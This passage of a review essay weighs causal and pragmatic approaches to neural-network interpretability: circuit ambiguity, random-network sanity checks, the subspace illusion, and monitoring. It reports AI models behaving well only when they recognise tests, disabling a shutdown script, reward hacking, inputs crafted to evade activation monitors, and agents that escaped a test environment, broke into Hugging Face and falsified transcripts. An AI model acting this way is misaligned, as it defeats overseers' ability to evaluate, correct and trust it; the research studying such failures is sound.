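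$$(a\wedge b)\vee(b\wedge c)\qquad\text{or}\qquad b\wedge(a\vee c)$$

In the layer trained to hold the variables, linear maps scored about 100% for the formula the network had learned. They scored only about 75% for the second formula in a network trained on the first, and about 65% for the first formula in a network trained on the second. Nonlinear maps scored close to 100% for both formulas in both networks. Linear maps therefore identified the right algorithm in networks whose algorithm was already known, but interchange training with a fixed location tends to produce a representation that linear maps can easily find. A network that learned the task without interchange training might store the variables differently.

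A map restricted to linear functions may miss some concepts that seem to have nonlinear representations. For example, a nonlinear step helped DAS find a city's country, although the step may have computed part of the answer itself. Linear maps can also give misleading results, since in some of Sutter and colleagues' tests they scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but say they can't justify it formally.

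Testing on new material may be a better safeguard than requiring linearity. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely new names, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised Pythia-410M. On the trained model, the nonlinear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. The map for the random network had apparently memorised facts about particular names. This is only one model and one task, but I think it is the most useful result in the paper, because the test with new names separated a real mechanism from an invented one without assuming linearity.

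### Many explanations of one small network

Limiting the map does not help if the network really contains several structures that pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

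They tried removing each possible set of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the interpretations of each circuit, meaning the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and together they had 159 perfect matches, not counting those contained in larger ones.

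The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

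These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can hold two copies of a variable, as Alpaca seems to when its later layers copy the results of its comparisons, and two explanations that each locate one copy would both be right. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. It is more serious that two different algorithms passed every interchange test, since these tests are supposed to reveal which steps a network goes through.

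### Better questions narrow the choice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of redundancy and a way to resolve it. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, we set every unit outside it to 0. The circuits that keep only $A$, only $B$, or both all reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, and no rule that treats the two alike can break it.

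We can tell apart circuits that fit the model equally well by also testing what each one implies about intervening on a single unit. A circuit that leaves out a unit implies that changing that unit has no effect.

| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, with $A$ set to 1 | $X=0$, with $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only $A$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only $B$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
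| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In this example we know which interventions to add, but in a large network the redundant pathways may be active only in certain contexts. Finding the interventions that separate them is an unsolved problem.

Another approach is to ask whether two models share an explanation without first working out what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models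 share an interpretation, each should come out closer about half the time. With two comparisons in each of $n$ rounds, and $s$ the number in which the model's own variant is closer, the score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

The score is 0 if a model's own variant is closer in all 20 comparisons from 10 rounds, and 0.9 if it is closer in 11 of them.

Sun and Toneva checked this on transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high against each other. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and sorting networks scored 0.01 against counting networks. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, while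 the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This fits earlier circuit studies, which found one mechanism across the GPT-2 models and another across the Pythia models.

A researcher could therefore study a small Pythia model and have some reason to apply the explanation to a larger one. But the test doesn't solve the problem Méloux and colleagues raised. It requires a circuit for each model to determine which components are safe to alter, and a model may have many circuits. It also doesn't show which of several explanations is correct.

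### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the many comparisons it made. The equivalent test in interpretability is to run a method on a network with random weights.

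Sparse autoencoders do surprisingly well on transformers with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and they tested whether the description could be used to identify the tokens that activate the feature. Scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the gap was larger in the smallest models. Scores were close to chance only in a control where the same word received a new random vector each time it appeared.

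A random transformer still gives each word a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "serendipitous" from it, and the description will be accurate. The description score therefore doesn't measure what the model has learned. A trained model's features may still be meaningful, because those in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while those in the random models mostly continued to respond to one or a few.

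Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They either froze some of its weights at random values or forced each feature's direction to stay close to its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on how easily their features could be described (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

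The causal editing result is the most worrying, because interventions are supposed to be more reliable tests. However, the version that kept directions close to their random starting points still left room for learning. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned feature. The comparison is good evidence that the benchmarks are too easy, but weaker evidence that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing useful.

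*The Dead Salmons* proposes a statistical test to deal with such cases. A researcher computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks, and calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 randomised networks does as well as the trained one, the estimated p-value is $\hat p=1/21$, or about 0.048. For methods applied after training, the test does not require retraining the language model.

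Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed this test only at the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes for the locations of places clearly passed at the last layers, although much of the information was already in the initial word vectors. When a sentiment probe fails, the layer may still contain information about sentiment, but the probe gives no good evidence that training put it there.

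Passing the test is a minimal requirement, as *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges. Both XOR algorithms would presumably beat a random network, so the test can't distinguish between them. What the test measures also depends on what is randomised. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe can fit noise, while randomising the later layers tests whether they add anything to the word vectors.

### Is the subspace illusion an illusion?

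A method can also find a false mechanism in a trained network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a swap can succeed by combining two unrelated directions. One direction varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but doesn't vary with the input, so they call it dormant. The misleading direction is their sum:

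$$v_{\text{illusory}}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}}+v_{\text{dormant}})$$

They illustrate this with a tiny network whose three hidden values are $(x,0,x)$ and whose output is $0h_1+2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. Replacing the base's component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ with the source's gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is then $2\times2+1=5$, as we would expect if that direction carried the input. But on ordinary inputs $h_2$ is always zero and $h_1$ has no effect, so the output comes entirely from $h_3$, which the replacement doesn't change.

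Makelov and colleagues report such directions in GPT-2 when it completes sentences with names and when it recalls facts. They connect these directions to the finding by Hase and colleagues that editing a fact works about equally well in layers where causal tracing doesn't find it. Such an edit can create its own dormant pathway, so it can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the test for illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the output, repeats the swap with what remains, and counts the direction as illusory if the effect is much smaller. For the third hidden value, which really does carry the input, the repeated swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejects it as illusory.

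Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. In the experiment with names, interchange intervention accuracy in the feed-forward layers was at most 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the swap shifted the model's preference between the two names, and that preference can shift a lot without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues take the low accuracy to mean that the search found nothing, and they would consider a real case an interesting fact about the network's geometry rather than an illusion.

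I think the reply succeeds against the test but not the underlying worry. In the small network, setting $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero leaves the output unchanged on every ordinary input, so a researcher who says they carry the input is wrong about how the network normally works. The idle unit in Grant and colleagues' example raises the same problem. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method altogether. They used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream for the position of the names, and confirmed it by tracing how other components write to it and read from it. Such checks are more convincing than a successful swap alone.

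### Does a circuit survive a change of prompts or test?

The score for a circuit depends on what replaces the rest of the network. In the network with two copies of $X$, suppose the circuit keeps only $A$ and half the inputs are 1. We can reasonably measure the circuit's accuracy in any of three ways. If we replace $B$ with 0, its accuracy is 100%. If we replace $B$ with its value on another random input, the circuit is wrong whenever $X=0$ and the other input is 1, so its accuracy is 75%. If we replace $B$ with 1, the output is always 1, so its accuracy is 50%.

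Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found in 2024 that faithfulness scores for published circuits in language models were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about how to ablate the rest of the model. A high score with one kind of ablation is therefore weak evidence that the circuit would score well with another.

Explanations can also be tested by changing the prompts. *The Dead Salmons* reports that circuits often fail to generalise to new inputs, and that small changes to the experiment can change which circuit a method finds. Results for explanations based on variables are mixed. The alignments for Alpaca's price comparisons held when the prompt changed, and the trained Pythia model's alignment held with new names. But Muratore and Mathis's subspace for multiple-choice answers often failed when the base question used digits, although the model still answered correctly.

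That last case suggests that a circuit can fail on new prompts for two reasons. The original explanation may have been wrong, or it may have been right about a mechanism that the model doesn't use for the new prompts. To distinguish them, a researcher can test the same circuit on both sets of prompts with several kinds of ablation, then search for a new circuit on the new prompts. If the old circuit still works on the original prompts under every ablation, the model probably uses a different mechanism for the new ones.

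### When does it matter which explanation is right?

A developer can often ignore the ambiguity when steering a model. In the network with two copies, setting either $A$ or $B$ to 1 makes the output 1, so the developer can use either one. Even steering through a dormant pathway is acceptable if it works on the inputs the model will receive and its side effects are tolerable, and the developer can measure both directly.

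It matters much more when the aim is to prevent a behaviour. To keep the output at 0, the developer has to hold both units at 0. A developer who believed $A$ was the whole mechanism would switch it off and find that the behaviour continued. Similarly, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment returned through features they had not blocked.

The ambiguity doesn't harm predictions on familiar inputs, but it could cause serious errors on unfamiliar ones. If $A$ stops copying the input in some new setting, the circuit with only $A$ predicts 0 when $X=1$, while the network still outputs 1. However, researchers can score an explanation's predictions without first proving that the explanation is unique. Huang and colleagues did this when they forecast errors on altered prompts, and Campos and colleagues added random subspaces as a control. A map that had only memorised its training examples should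 do badly in such a test.

If two algorithms predict the same result for every input and intervention, a developer can leave the choice between them open. Méloux and colleagues compare this case to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. However, finding one explanation that passes the tests is not enough to show that a model has no other route to a dangerous behaviour, because that claim covers every pathway in the network.

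## Is a causal guarantee needed if a tool already works?

A developer who can already steer a model or forecast its errors may see little point in proving that one explanation of its behaviour is correct. Joshi and colleagues reply that without some argument that the explanation is correct, we can't tell where a working tool will fail. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind prefers to choose a task that matters and see which tools solve it. Both sides want tests under changed conditions, but they differ mainly on whether theory can identify the dangerous conditions in advance. Nobody has properly tested that yet.

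### Saying exactly what was measured

Joshi and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about a model's internals to state what quantity they estimated (the estimand), which interventions they allowed, and which explanations their evidence does not rule out.

Suppose a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations, gets politer answers, and writes that the model represents politeness along this direction. A more exact claim would be that adding up to twice the vector at layer 12 raises the average politeness score on customer-service prompts. That claim leaves open whether other vectors would work equally well and whether the model uses the direction when nobody is steering it.

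The exact version is narrower, but it is more useful to someone who wants to steer answers to medical questions, because it makes clear that nobody has measured the effect on those questions. Joshi and colleagues also describe what would support the stronger claim. The vector should keep working on other kinds of prompt and act on a limited subspace. Ideally, its effects should also combine with the rest of the model's computation as a causal model predicts.

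Supporters of causal guarantees also argue that stating a method's assumptions tells people what to check. Even an unsupervised method depends on people to select data in which the concepts vary or to label the features afterwards. Before using a method, a developer can check, for example, whether sentiment and topic vary independently in the training texts.

Brain imaging offers a precedent. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, research groups got different results when they used the same brain scans to answer the same question. Critics also complained that brain imaging offered predictions instead of explanations of how the brain works, and so had little clinical relevance. The paper proposes treating an interpretability method as a statistical estimator and the explanation as the unknown quantity it estimates. Researchers should then report how uncertain their estimate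 is and which rival explanations they tested.

### An audit of 50 papers

Joshi and colleagues labelled 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often claims exceed their evidence. They gave each claim two levels from Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual, one for what the method could establish and one for what the wording asserted. Few papers state an estimand, so the annotators inferred the level of the wording from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

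For example, researchers might train a probe and conclude that a layer "encodes" truthfulness. The probe establishes only an association, but "encodes" can suggest a counterfactual claim, so the audit would record a possible gap of two levels. Roughly half of the claims had a gap. Authors often described patching experiments as finding "the" circuit, or stated results from one set of prompts as general facts.

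The figure depends heavily on how the annotators interpreted the verbs. An annotator who reads "encodes" as "allows a classifier to recover" would find fewer gaps. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the verbs may be a convention of the field. Even if the 186 claims were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, or more if claims from the same paper tend to have the same fault.

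The labelling also needs more checking. The main annotator's average confidence was 4.9 for claims without a gap and 4.0 for claims with a gap of two levels. But annotators' agreement on confidence was only 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Joshi and colleagues warn that the pattern may reflect "model-specific calibration", which suggests that language models did at least some of the annotation. The low agreement concerns confidence, so it does not directly undermine the finding that half the claims had gaps.

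The audit is reasonable evidence that the field uses causal language loosely, but it does not show that the findings are wrong, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. A more informative study would follow the same claims over time and check whether those with gaps fail more often on new prompts or models.

### Why DeepMind's team judges methods by tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why DeepMind's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Full reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already proved useful. They now start from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a proxy task, an objective test they can run on today's models. Success on a good proxy would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal.

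The team made this change partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately a sparse dictionary could rebuild activations. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar inputs. The prediction was mostly false, as the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues showed. The team made autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considers them useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

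Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic had a success with steering that supported the same conclusion. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method.

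Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. In one experiment, a model solves mathematics problems in a terminal and learns that it will be shut down before it can finish them. It can disable the shutdown script, and sometimes does so even when the prompt asks it to allow the shutdown. Applying interpretability tools to Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been expensive, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused by two instructions it could not follow together. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

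This was a causal experiment that varied the prompt. It tested the explanation directly and took little effort. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering and probes, and developing more complicated ones only when these fail.

One commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post objected that nobody could have predicted how the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's or Darwin's, would be useful. Nanda and colleagues concede that a focus on near-term tasks may miss such discoveries. They want part of the field to keep doing open-ended research, though they disagree about how large that part should be. The same argument could justify continued work on CRL, whose benefits may take years to appear.

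### What can a good score rule out?

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a tool would pass the proxy task but fail elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues themselves illustrate this danger with a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now".

Suppose such a detector catches 95% of lies on a test set where every lie comes with a written admission. It might be detecting an intention to deceive, or only the words of the admission, and either would explain the score. A second test, using lies without written admissions, would distinguish the two. The detector should still catch most of these lies if it detects intentions, but very few if it relies on admissions.

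The pragmatists can answer that they already run such second tests. Nanda and colleagues tell researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, to try other kinds of input, and to replace a proxy that stops tracking the goal. They also allow the proxy task to be a prediction derived from an explanation, so that it tests understanding. They could add that a uniqueness theorem needs the same checks, since its guarantee holds only if the model satisfies the assumptions. On refusal, sparse shift autoencoders did slightly worse than an ordinary probe.

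Stress tests are useful, but they find only the failures that somebody thinks to test for. Causal theory can sometimes reveal a gap in the evidence beforehand. For instance, if every lie in the training data is also an admission, more data of the same kind won't help separate the two. But a careful researcher would notice that without a theorem, so causal representation learning has to predict failures that are harder to foresee.

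Joshi and colleagues say that identifiability makes the failure of autoencoder probes under shift "predictable rather than surprising". So far they have only explained the failure after it happened, and they concede that they have not yet tested such predictions in advance. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that knowing a model's mechanisms often helped to identify its wrong answers after the prompts changed. Their predictions used causal knowledge of a particular model but did not depend on a uniqueness theorem.

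This question would be easy to test directly. Researchers could take a set of probes and steering vectors, list the changed conditions under which they might be used, and ask both causal theorists and people who had only looked at a few stress tests to predict the failures before anyone ran the experiments. If the causal theorists did no better, their framework would still help researchers word their claims, but it would not help them deploy the tools.

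How much certainty a developer needs also depends on the decision, because finding a problem takes much less causal knowledge than ruling one out. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the rise from 0% to 8% was a good reason to distrust the original test, even if the vector was imperfect. But 8% was not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use, because steering might have missed some of its awareness of being tested or changed its behaviour in other ways. For the same reason, 0% after steering would not have shown that the model was safe.

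*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of the DeepMind post, warns that the harder researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal. Yogesh goes further in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, arguing that researchers must choose between understanding the machine and improving the metric. That choice is not always necessary, since the Gemini experiment did both, but the warning is fair for cases where a metric improves and nobody can explain why.

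### Which of Anthropic's new priorities are causal?

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain fully how neural networks work by splitting them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

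Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The method that worked with so little effort on Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore miss more in newer models.

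Monitoring doesn't always require causal knowledge. A smoke alarm is useful even though smoke doesn't cause fires, and a monitor can rely on a signal that merely accompanies bad behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal of this kind for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. Causal questions matter when a developer wants to know whether the signal will persist in new conditions, or whether suppressing it would stop the cheating.

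Investigating an incident is a causal task. Suppose an agent hides a disallowed action, and investigators suspect a sentence in its instructions that threatened a penalty for mistakes. They rerun the task many times with and without the sentence, and the agent hides the action in 30% of runs with it and 5% without it. On average, the sentence increases the rate of hiding by 25 percentage points.

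To explain the original incident, the investigators need to know how likely it is that the agent would have behaved properly without the threat. A standard result in causal inference gives a lower bound:

$$P(\text{no cover-up without the threat}\mid\text{cover-up with it})\ \ge\ \frac{0.30-0.05}{0.30}\approx 0.83$$

So if the reruns reproduce the original conditions, the probability that the threat was necessary is at least 83%. This useful guarantee requires no access to the model's activations. It doesn't require CRL either, because the suspected cause is a sentence that anyone can delete. CRL might help if the suspected cause were an internal state that nobody had named, such as an unstated belief about how a grader works.

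Lindsey's summary of the team's directions does not mention CRL, and the team's recent tools do not depend on uniqueness theorems. One example is an improvement to the Jacobian lens, which Komanduri and colleagues used to estimate the word a model was closest to producing. The original lens averages the effects of small changes at many token positions equally, even though some positions add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, instead group similar activations, estimate the effects for each group, and learn to give little weight to groups that produce poor results. They judged the new version by its performance, much as the DeepMind team would, and found that it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

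The team still studies causal questions. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. The researchers can test this claim by intervening on the feature, without first proving that it is unique.

### Should symmetry define an explanation?

Barbiero and colleagues proposed in 2026 defining interpretability through symmetries, which are changes that should leave an explanation's meaning intact. As Joshi and colleagues summarise the argument, if two internal descriptions produce the same behaviour and one is a transformed version of the other, any difference between the resulting explanations comes from the researcher's choice of description.

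Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 2, replaces negative results with zero, and passes the result on with a weight of 3. For an input of 1, its activity is 2 and its contribution is 6. If we multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the activity becomes 20, but the contribution is still 6 and the network behaves exactly as before. A method that ranks neurons' importance by activity would rank this one much higher after the change. A method that measures the effect of setting the neuron to zero would give the same answer both times, so it respects this rescaling symmetry.

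This sensible requirement complements identifiability, because a symmetry specifies which differences an explanation should ignore and identifiability concerns which differences the evidence can settle. In the earlier reviews example, an explanation based on sentiment alone fails the requirement until evidence rules out the rotated axes.

Joshi and colleagues object that the proposal does not yet explain how breaking a symmetry leads to particular failures, so a developer can't easily use it to decide what to fix. They also object that favouring symmetries people find natural might lead researchers to overlook parts of the network that matter to its behaviour but don't fit human ideas. The first objection applies almost equally to CRL, where researchers have not yet shown that a lack of uniqueness predicts particular failures.

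### Models that repair or disguise themselves

A more fundamental criticism concerns what some safety researchers call the causal-mechanistic paradigm, the belief that we can break an AI system into small causal parts and use them to explain its behaviour precisely. The critics argue that a network can produce the same behaviour in so many ways that explaining one of them gives little security.

Networks can compensate for damage. McGrath and colleagues removed layers from a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla while it recalled facts. Some layers contributed a lot to the right answer, yet removing them did little harm because later layers changed their own contributions. These changes typically made up for about 70% of the removed layer's contribution. If a layer contributed 10 points to the score for the right answer, removing it might lower the score by only 3.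 The compensation developed even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by switching off random parts of a network during training.

Because other components can compensate for one that is removed, simple ablation is a poor test of whether a component normally matters. But McGrath and colleagues discovered this compensation through interventions, comparing a layer's direct contribution with the total effect of removing it. A causal model can include a backup that becomes active when another part fails. The result therefore supports building more complete causal models, though it also suggests they may have to be complicated.

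Attacks designed to fool the monitor are harder to deal with. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful answers while its activations looked harmless to a monitor. The inputs they found defeated linear probes, more flexible classifiers, sparse autoencoders and detectors of unusual activations. The monitors caught almost none of the harmful cases, and the model still gave harmful answers more than 90% of the time. When the researchers retrained a monitor on all the previous attacks, they found new inputs that evaded it, even after more than 70 rounds of retraining.

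The attackers could optimise their inputs directly against the model and its monitor, sometimes by altering the input's internal representation instead of writing text. An ordinary user can't do that, but a developer who trained a model to avoid setting off its monitor might produce similar disguises by accident.

These experiments weaken any guarantee that covers only the harmful activations researchers have seen. They don't give a reason to prefer pragmatic tools either, because the defeated monitors included the kind of probe that does well on proxy tasks. A causal account would offer more protection if it found something that every route to a harmful answer had to pass through, but nobody has shown that a language model contains such a bottleneck.

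An explanation of a model may also stop being accurate when the model changes. Causal abstraction describes a network with fixed weights, and companies often update their models. Some findings still hold after retraining, as the probes for harmful requests partly did, but others may not. A guarantee about one version therefore needs new evidence before anyone applies it to the next.

### Who could test this on a frontier model?

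CRL researchers have worked with much smaller models than the companies have. The table compares the largest language models in several experiments covered so far.

| Method | Largest language model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CRL: links between concepts in a sequence | Pythia-160M | 0.16 billion |
| CRL: sparse shift autoencoders | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion |
| CRL: causal differentiating concepts | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion |
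| Predicting errors in judgements of code | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 billion |
| Early stopping during fine-tuning | DeepSeek-V3.1 | more than 200 billion |
| Steering against awareness of tests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not published |
| Reading reasoning and changing prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published |

The largest open model here has at least 25 times as many parameters as the largest one in the CRL experiments, and the most capable current models are newer than either. Nanda and colleagues are wary of conclusions from very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, because these models may have quirks that larger ones don't share. The experiment on sequences used a model of about that size. Models with 8 billion parameters are a better guide, but they lack many abilities that worry safety researchers, such as carrying out long tasks as agents.

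Joshi and colleagues point out that an identifiability proof holds regardless of a model's size, the amount of data or computing power. The resources needed to apply it depend on the method. A sparse shift autoencoder works on the activations of one layer, so the resources needed to fit it depend more on the number of dimensions and concepts than on the model's total number of parameters. A developer that already runs a frontier model for millions of users could afford to collect the activations.

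The sequence method would be much harder to scale, because it has to allow for a link from every concept to every other. With 3,072 concepts, the matrix for one time step has about 9.4 million entries. With 65,536 concepts, the size of the dictionary that Miller and colleagues used, it has about 4.3 billion, so covering the previous 20 tokens would take 86 billion. Most links might be zero, but the method has to identify which. For every CRL method, a larger model also makes it harder to check whether the assumptions hold, because nobody has a list of what the model represents.

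Access is a more basic obstacle than cost. Outsiders can change a closed model's prompts and record its answers, which is enough for the experiment with the threatening sentence, but they normally cannot read or overwrite its activations. Academic researchers who want to do that need an open model or the company's cooperation. Open tools make it easier to work with open models. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code for their lens and a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, which is over three times the size of the models in the main CRL experiments.

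Outside investigators may not get to examine the model, even when a company invites them in. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

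METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. He thinks this is partly because the tools are immature, but without the model, nobody could have rerun the incident with a changed activation or even a changed prompt.
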